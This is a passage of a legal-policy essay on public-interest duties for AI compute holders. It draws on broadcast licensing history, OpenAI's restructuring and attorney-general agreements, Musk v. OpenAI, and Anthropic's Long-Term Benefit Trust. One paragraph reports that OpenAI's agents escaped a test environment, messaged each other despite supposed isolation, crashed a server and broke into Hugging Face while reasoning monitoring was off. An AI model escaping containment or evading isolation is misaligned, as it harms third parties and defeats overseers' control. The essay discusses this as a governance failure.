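Scarcity can also fade. Cable, satellite and then the internet gave audiences many more channels. Berresford's FCC staff paper, *The Scarcity Rationale for Regulating Traditional Broadcasting*, is subtitled "An Idea Whose Time Has Passed." The Supreme Court gives broadcasters' speech less protection, and it refused to extend that treatment to cable operators in 1994 and to the internet in 1997. Yet it has never overruled *Red Lion*, and in 1984 it said it would wait for a signal from Congress or the FCC before reconsidering the rationale. The statute has no date or test for ending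 the duty when the shortage ends. A compute law based on shortage should include one, such as a rule that the duty lapses unless a yearly finding on prices and waiting times shows that the shortage continues.

### What Fowler and Brenner proposed, and the end of the fairness doctrine

Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan appointed to lead the FCC in 1981, wanted to abandon the trustee model. *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation* (1982), which he wrote with his aide Daniel Brenner, proposed treating broadcasters as ordinary businesses and letting audiences decide what served the public interest by choosing what to watch. Existing stations would get secure rights to their frequencies and could sell them freely. In return, the government could charge for exclusive use and spend the money on non-commercial programmes.

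The weakness in their test of the public interest is that advertisers paid for most programmes and valued some viewers more than others, so a programme that many poor or elderly people wanted might never be made. The fee is the more useful idea for compute. A legislature could tax large clusters and use the proceeds to buy computing time for public research, without any official having to judge whether a company had used its own chips well. The tax also would not depend on a theory of who owns the chips. But it would not stop a company from refusing a customer or releasing a dangerous model.

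The FCC reported in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, an effect that *Red Lion* had called speculative. Much of the evidence came from broadcasters, who wanted the rule repealed, but the FCC also pointed to the growth in the number of outlets. Bork's 1986 decision then allowed the FCC to end the doctrine itself, by holding that Congress had not written it into law in 1959. Congress passed a bill in 1987 that would have done so, but Reagan vetoed it. That August, the FCC dropped the doctrine in a dispute over a Syracuse station's advertisements for a nuclear power plant.

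An appeals court upheld the repeal of the fairness doctrine in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. The rules on personal attacks and political editorials, which *Red Lion* had upheld, survived until 2000. The general duty to serve the public interest remained, as did a statute that requires stations to offer rival candidates equal time. In *Red Lion* the justices had called the fairness rules "far more explicit" than the general standard, so the repeal removed some of the clearer guidance on what a station owed.

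### WLBT and the viewers' right to be heard

The main case on enforcement concerned WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, whose main service area was almost 45% Black. In 1955 viewers complained that the station had cut off a network programme on race relations featuring a lawyer from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and shown a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Two years later it broadcast a pro-segregation programme and refused airtime to the other side. The FCC still renewed its licence in 1958, on the ground that these were isolated failures.

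WLBT's next renewal came up in 1964. According to the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, Everett Parker, who ran the communications office of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, trained a group of white residents to monitor the station's broadcasts. The church and two black civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and R.L.T. Smith, then asked the FCC to refuse renewal. The FCC would not admit them as parties because it recognised only economic injury or electrical interference, and viewers could show no harm beyond what the general public had suffered. Without holding a hearing, it renewed WLBT's licence for one year on condition that the station stop discriminating.

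The viewers appealed and won. In *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*, Burger (1966) pointed out that the FCC's rule would admit a company that competed with the station's owner only in selling appliances, but exclude the people who watched the station. The FCC had conceded that it could not monitor thousands of licensees. Audience representatives could help it, and would let the agency act as a judge instead of an accuser. Burger wrote that a broadcast licence is "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty".

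The FCC admitted the viewers and held a hearing, but in its 1968 decision it again ruled for the station's owner, Lamar Life. In June 1969 the D.C. Circuit threw out that renewal too, in its second *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* decision. It found that the agency had treated the viewers as opponents and wrongly made them prove their case, when the station should have had to justify its renewal. The court considered the agency's conduct "beyond repair" and told it to invite new applicants.

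In 1971 the FCC handed the station to a temporary operator, Communications Improvement, which had a biracial board. Its manager, William Dilday, was the first African American to run a television station in the South. A group chaired by Henry bought the station in 1979, according to a historical marker transcribed in HMDB's *WLBT-TV*. The station stayed on the air throughout because the FCC could give the frequency to another operator, much as a court can replace a trustee.

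A regulator would find it harder to replace the operator of a data centre. The company would still own the chips, and its customers' work would be running on them. A statute could require large holders to prepare for an outside manager to take over, but a court would probably ask the public to pay for using the property.

### How often the FCC refuses renewal

Lamar Life lost its licence sixteen years after the first complaint. The FCC has renewed nearly every licence that has come before it. Only one other television station, WJIM in Lansing, Michigan, has lost its licence over the fairness rules, and it recovered the licence on appeal. A few stations have lost theirs for other reasons. RKO General, for example, lost its Boston station's licence in the early 1980s because the company had been dishonest with the FCC.

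Legal standing has often given viewers little more than a chance to object. *National Ass'n for Better Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission* (Wilkey, 1978) describes a Los Angeles case in which a viewers' group challenged a station's programmes and accused it of breaking promises to the FCC, but the FCC renewed its licence without a hearing. Geller, a former FCC general counsel, explained part of the difficulty. An agency can easily turn down a station that offers no local programmes, but it is much harder to judge whether a station's whole output has been good enough.

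In 1996 Congress made the FCC even less likely to refuse renewal. The FCC must now renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations or pattern of abuse. It may consider rival applicants only after it has refused the existing holder. Refusal is also so severe that officials hesitate to use it, although the FCC can impose fines or shorter licence terms for lesser faults. A duty on compute holders would need penalties that a regulator would be willing to use.

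### The public-interest standard in 2025 and 2026

Broadcasters can fear a power even if the FCC rarely uses it. Carr became chairman in January 2025 and promised to enforce the public-interest duty more strictly. That July the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns the CBS network, after the buyer agreed to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. In September Carr objected to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on the ABC network, and said of the companies involved, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days.

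In April 2026 the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had "the glow of an expectant widow". President Trump criticised the joke, and the next day the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for early renewal of licences that ran until at least 2028. Its letter, quoted in TheWrap's *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, relied on the public-interest standard. The agency said it was investigating whether the diversity policies of ABC's owner, Disney, had led to employment discrimination, and that Disney had not answered its questions properly.

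ABC sued in August. Former FCC officials who served under presidents from Reagan to Biden supported the network and told the court that the agency had not used early renewal in more than 50 years, according to RadarOnline's *Former FCC Bosses Turn on Trump's Pick Brendan Carr* (2026). On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review. She found that ABC would probably prove retaliation for its speech, and that the threat to its licences was serious enough to intimidate an ordinary broadcaster, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*.

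The judge found that the threat had already influenced ABC's decision to put an interview with a political candidate, James Talarico, on YouTube instead of television, according to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*. She also linked the threat to ABC's decision to stream a July speech by Trump instead of airing it on television. Carr had responded to that decision with a further threat, suggesting that it could count against license renewal. Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026) accused him of treating the public-interest standard as permission to interfere with the press.

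Government lawyers replied that the FCC must be free to investigate whether stations obey the law (Kunzelman and Bedayn, *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*). Carr expects to win on appeal. He also said the agency was acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts" (TV Technology, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*). The injunction is preliminary, and AliKhan declined to forbid other threats. After the ruling, the FCC's only Democrat, Anna Gomez, called the agency a "paper tiger" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). But ABC had to sue and spent seven months under the threat before a court stopped the review.

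Carr's defenders can fairly say that an agency that neglected a duty for decades will look selective whenever it starts to enforce it. This is a reason to distrust the standard as well as the official, because nobody can tell an honest review from a vindictive one when the duty is undefined and there are few earlier cases to compare. A compute regulator with the same power could threaten a developer because its model gave answers the president disliked. Fixed review dates and duties that an auditor can measure would make such threats harder to carry out or hide.

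### The grants that compute companies receive

The trustee model fits chips poorly, mainly because the state does not allocate them. Two data centres also do not interfere with each other the way two stations on one frequency do, so the government does not need to choose who may run one. But the companies that own or rent compute depend on the state for other things, and a legislature could attach duties to those.

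Of the resources an AI company uses, a grid connection most resembles a broadcast licence. Regulators supervise how utilities share out limited transmission capacity, and a large data centre can use power that a later applicant then has to wait for. In return, the company might agree to cut its demand in an emergency or to reserve some computing time for public research. The first condition is much more closely tied to the scarce resource, because saving power relieves the shortage that the data centre causes. The company also pays for its connection and its electricity, so it does not receive them for free.

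Building permits give the state some leverage, but mostly before construction starts. They normally last as long as the building, so regulators have no renewal date at which to review the owner's conduct. The Constitution also limits the conditions an agency may attach to a permit. Subsidies and tax relief are easier to use. A company that doesn't like the terms can decline the money, and the state can demand repayment from a company that breaks them. But a company rich enough to build without help would escape the duty.

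The United States government can already use export licences to set terms for the sale of advanced chips abroad, including who may use them and how the buyer must protect them. It can impose new terms on later shipments, much as it can when a broadcaster renews its licence. Because chips age within a few years, a foreign buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying new ones. But these licences exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and they do not cover chips that an American company buys and uses at home.

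## OpenAI's charitable mission in court and before the attorneys general

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that began as a charity. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation with a public purpose. The public's claim on it therefore rests on an obligation that its founders and donors created, rather than on a government grant, as with broadcasters. OpenAI has since become a business that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. That change led to a detailed agreement with two state attorneys general and to a three-week trial.

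### How a charity's assets become tied to its purpose

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn a surplus, but it can't pay it out to its founders or directors. Its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it, states its purpose, and the law treats its property as held for that purpose. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953), the Supreme Court of California held that a corporation organised only for charity holds everything it owns under a charitable trust, even if donors say nothing about how it should use their gifts.

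A charity's purpose binds its directors even when they find another way to do good. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the directors of a Los Angeles charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. A California appeals court refused to allow this, however fair the rent, because the charity's founding document committed it to running a hospital. OpenAI's critics similarly argue that a foundation could grow very rich by giving up control of its technology and still abandon its mission.

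OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware, committed it to funding AI research for the public benefit and to open-sourcing its technology "when applicable". It stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated its property to these purposes. In a later version, the stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

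An attorney general can enforce a certificate of incorporation against the directors, but OpenAI's gave its directors a lot of discretion. The phrase "when applicable" let them decide what to publish, and the certificate did not prohibit a for-profit subsidiary.

The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. But OpenAI made these promises on its website to no particular party, so nobody gained a contract to enforce. Humanity is also a difficult beneficiary for a court to work with because its members' interests can conflict. A patient waiting for a new drug and a person afraid of an engineered virus may want opposite decisions about the same model. At most, a court could use the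 charter as evidence of what the purpose in the certificate means.

### The road to the 2025 restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has always controlled it. OpenAI capped investors' returns (at 100 times their investment for the first round), and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control of OpenAI to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and he returned within days. The directors still had legal power over the company, but they could not use it once the staff and the main investor opposed them. Any arrangement that relies on a board to restrain a frontier developer has the same weakness.

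In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, hired an investment bank to advise her, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the structure announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public benefit).

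The foundation received about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest, according to Fortune (2026). The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits. The foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, it held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

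The property the foundation holds for humanity is therefore almost entirely shares and the voting rights attached to some of them. The model weights belong to the business, and most of the chips belong to its cloud providers. The foundation can apply its charitable purpose to the weights and chips only through its control of OpenAI Group, so the strength of that control matters more than the size of the endowment.

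### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on behalf of the nonprofit and its subsidiaries. Jennings issued a separate Statement of No Objection in return for similar commitments.

The most important concession is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This is close to a trustee's duty of loyalty, but it applies only to those issues. The board of a public benefit corporation normally decides how to weigh shareholders' interests against everyone else's (Claims Journal, 2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance, and directors owe outsiders no duty merely because the company's stated purpose benefits them.

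It is unclear which decisions count as safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers from two advocacy groups, pointed out in November 2025 that these issues include every decision made by members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Other decisions might or might not count. If OpenAI gave scarce chips to a video application instead of medical research, its directors would probably treat this as a business decision and could put profit first. The clause therefore restricts the release of a dangerous model much more than it restricts how OpenAI uses its compute.

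The Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the same information as its directors.

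Only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the foundation holds those shares. During that time, the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new voting shares. The foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The memorandum therefore protects the foundation against the company's shareholders better than it protects the mission against the foundation's own directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board.

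A less noticed clause comes closest to a public claim on frontier models. It requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the research, models, staff and other resources the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. A foundation that funds disease research could use this clause to get access to the company's best models. The clause's list of example resources does not include chips, and the memorandum does not mention OpenAI's earlier pledge of compute for safety research.

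The foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. The attorney general can demand further information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. These terms give the state time to go to court before a transaction closes, but they do not give it a veto.

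The first commitment in the memorandum is to keep both headquarters in California, and its opening paragraphs praise OpenAI's contribution to the state's jobs and economy. A state official can reasonably want to protect these benefits, but that interest also gives the official who enforces the mission a reason to avoid a dispute that might drive the company away, even though most of the mission's beneficiaries live outside California.

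### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

The memorandum sets no fines or automatic consequences for breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could declare OpenAI's obligations or order it to comply. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The California Attorney General also kept his office's existing powers. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. Under general charity law, an attorney general can ask a court to recover misused assets or remove directors who have seriously breached their duties. But these remedies are slow and drastic. Like the FCC's power to refuse a licence, they may seem too severe for an ordinary failure.

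California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, sets a smaller penalty of up to $1 million for each violation when a developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. That is very little for OpenAI, but a court can impose it without disturbing the company's ownership or management. A compute statute would need penalties between these two levels, such as a daily fine that rises until the holder complies.

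Enforcement inside OpenAI is weaker than the agreement's wording suggests. If the company ignored the safety committee, the foundation could enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be acting against themselves. To manage this conflict, the memorandum provides for annual training on fiduciary duties, given by the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers, but this doesn't give the foundation a majority of independent directors.

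### Why donors, employees and the public usually cannot sue

The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, whom the Delaware Department of Justice identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". In most cases nobody else can go to court for them. A member of the public who thinks a charity has betrayed its purpose can usually only complain to the state, whereas any Californian could bring a claim over Mono Lake, and WLBT's viewers won the right to take part in its licence renewal.

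Donors have little more power because a completed gift no longer belongs to them. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had given money for nursing scholarships, and the university then closed its nursing school. The Supreme Court of Connecticut held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to enforce the gift's terms. Defenders of this rule usually argue that charities would otherwise spend their gifts on lawsuits, and that different donors might obtain conflicting court orders against them.

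There are exceptions. In California, a charity's directors and officers can sue, and so can people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. Many other states let the person who created a charitable trust enforce it. Courts sometimes also let beneficiaries with a special interest sue. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court allowed elderly women eligible for a charitable home to challenge a plan to close it.

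A special interest has to set a person apart from the public, so it is harder to show when a charity's purpose is very broad. The women in Washington belonged to a small group who could expect a place to live, but nobody has a special interest in a benefit intended for everyone. OpenAI's employees know more about its conduct than most outsiders, but that knowledge does not give them a legal interest. In 2025, twelve former employees who wanted to support the case against OpenAI asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief and did not become parties.

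The public therefore depends on two elected officials with many other responsibilities. The concessions of 2025 exist because Jennings and Bonta took OpenAI seriously. Their successors may have different priorities, and no citizen could force them to act. A compute statute could keep the attorney general as the main enforcer but let a small number of qualified groups sue if the attorney general did not act within a fixed period after a complaint.

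### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk came closest to enforcing OpenAI's purpose in court without the state's help. He co-founded the organisation, gave it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He dropped his first lawsuit, in California state court, and filed the present case in federal court in August 2024. The California attorney general's office declined to join him.

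Musk claimed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the judge and jury would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk created a trust and, if so, whether the restructuring violated it. If Musk had created a specific trust with his own gifts, he also had a better claim to standing than an ordinary donor.

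Musk asked the court to redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman removed. If he had won everything, he would have broken up a competitor in the name of charity. His motive helps explain why the law prefers a public official to bring such cases, though it doesn't show that his claim was wrong.

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the for-profit business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about an old journal entry that called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. According to the same article, Altman and Brockman replied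 that Musk had demanded control himself, tried to fold the venture into Tesla and stopped funding it when they refused.

Law professors Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard told the court that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity. They said it had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That evidence helps to show that the charity did not give its assets away. It is weaker evidence that the charity kept to its purpose, because the decision in *Queen of Angels* depended on the hospital's purpose, regardless of how much the lease earned.

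The case ended because the claims were filed too late. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years and one for unjust enrichment within two, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second, counting back from August 2024, and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later.

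Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case before trial because the timing was a factual dispute.

On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. Goldman quotes her as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot".

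No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI breached one. The jurors stopped after the first question on the verdict form, which concerned timing, so their verdict does not establish what William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told reporters, that they had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts". Molo's belief that he would have won on the merits is also untested. Most legal analysts had thought the case weak, according to the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn.

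Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. International Business Times reported over the summer that xAI had appealed to the same court in a separate trade secrets case, but on Musk's charity claims it mentioned only his promise. An appeals court normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, so the decision would be hard to overturn. If Musk succeeded, there would probably be further proceedings on the merits, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI breached it.

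The time limit reasonably protects employees and investors who made large commitments to OpenAI after 2019, since a court that unwound the company years later would upset their good-faith plans. But a charitable purpose has no end date, and OpenAI moved away from its original form in several steps. If a donor sues after the first step, a court may find that nothing has gone wrong yet, but a donor who waits for the last step may miss the deadline. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue over a charitable trust, so Musk's missed deadline did not decide what the state could do. A compute statute could require holders to announce each important change publicly, and could start the time limit from that announcement.

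### The agreement after its first year

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) published an assessment of 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight. It found possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to provide the foundation with resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It rated the other four partly compliant, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign opposed the restructuring, so its doubts are unsurprising, but it also credited OpenAI where it found evidence of compliance.

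The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers came from the Musk trial. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model release to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other releases. He also said that nobody had resisted. The committee is therefore not merely symbolic, but Kolter did not say which models it held back or why.

The strongest criticism concerns a security failure in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly isolated agents (models that act on their own over many steps) were exchanging messages. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on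 7 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server. Its monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not run on the tests involved.

Not For Private Gain argues that these decisions raise doubts about whether OpenAI followed the mission-only rule. The facts support a charge of carelessness better than one of disloyalty. A director who considers only the mission, as the rule requires, can still make a bad decision. To prove a breach of the rule, an attorney general would need evidence that the board, or someone acting for it, let money influence a safety decision. The public record does not show whether the safety committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

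The committee may also lack the resources to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public sign of staff assigned to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the agreements, however, the foundation is supposed to check the company's decisions on safety. A regulator supervising large compute holders would face a similar problem, because its right to halt a release would be of little use if it learned about the danger from the press.

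Whether the directors are independent depends on the definition used. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but the campaign says six of the foundation's ten directors at the time, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July run businesses that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which outside interests matter for independence.

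The campaign also found that making a promise enforceable can lead a company to promise less. OpenAI's main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, the Preparedness Framework, also covers models used inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Breaking the new framework can lead to a fine, but it applies mostly to models released outside the company. OpenAI may simply have matched the framework to the scope of the law. Even so, a statute that makes companies keep their own promises should also set a minimum for what they promise.

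OpenAI's clearest step since the assessment was to appoint Paul Christiano to the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions and later worked on model evaluations for the United States government. He also joined the safety committee, and he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. In its announcement, the foundation said that the appointment built on the commitments made to the attorneys general, and that in his government job Christiano would stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

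Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the foundation, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that graded the company after one year, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum for nonprofit control but not the intent, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Christiano adds expertise and a second independent voice to a committee that can stop a release, but directors who sit on both boards still hold a majority on the full foundation board.

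The memorandum also requires the company to write and publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It doesn't specify what the report must contain or require an outside audit. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what the safety committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", and whether the foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. New shareholders would then own part of a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety.

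## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and proposals for public ownership in trust

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Buyers received a stake in the company's profits but very little control over it. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most questions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board.

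The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a trust, with trustees and a trust agreement, but its only property is one voting share in Anthropic, so it holds no chips or models.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the share sale, is dated 26 October and was amended on 2 November. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of stock that the filing creates.

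| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company controlled by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
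| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |

The trust's share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share carries a majority in the elections for the other three. Neither share pays its holder anything. The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, but the founders own ordinary stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each founder, a stake worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

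The founders' majority will end about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, reports a side effect of the trust. Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

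### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees are paid by the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The trust is meant to have five trustees, but Anthropic named only three others when it announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee still serving at that time. Another founding trustee, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

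The trust acquired its power over the board gradually. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can ask for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would cost far more than it was worth.

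Suppose the trustees believed that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model. They could warn the board and, if it ignored them, replace up to four of the seven directors. The new majority could then stop the release or change the management. The trustees could not forbid the release themselves, as the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can, or dismiss the chief executive. Their power to replace directors is strong, but it would be slow to use against a release planned for the following week.

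It also depends on the trustees filling the board seats they control. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had appointed only three of the six sitting directors, and the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie.

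Even a full board of loyal appointees would have limited control over Anthropic's compute. The directors can decide who uses the weights, because Anthropic owns them, but most of the chips belong to cloud providers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Several of the contracts are non-cancellable, according to the L.A. Times, so Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if its directors choose slower growth and leave some of it unused.

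### The directors' duty and the trustees' duty

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The charter commits Anthropic to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

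The duty allows choices that an ordinary company's directors would find risky. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. In Gadinis's view, Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that doubt into account.

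But the law does little to make directors favor the public interest. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute, a decision satisfies the balancing duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it.

Section 367 limits who may sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. When Anthropic's shares began trading, the minimum fell from 2% of the company, about $22 billion at the offering price, to $2 million worth, or roughly 24,000 shares. A charity or a group of worried investors could afford that, but the section gives the same right to a hedge fund that thinks the directors are spending too much on safety.

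Directors strike the balance themselves, while the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company strikes it responsibly. Theirs is a purpose trust whose purpose matches the company's, so it includes the shareholders' financial interests. The trustees do not owe the public undivided loyalty, and their duty on safety is looser than the one OpenAI accepted in 2025, when it agreed that its directors would consider only the mission on safety questions.

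According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement lets Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough enforce the trustees' duty. These are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain. The company could take trustees to court for being too strict, but would have little reason to complain if they were too timid. State attorneys general enforce charitable trusts, but a trust that has to weigh investors' profits probably does not count as charitable. Anthropic's users and the wider public have no right to enforce the agreement.

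### How shareholders could override the trustees

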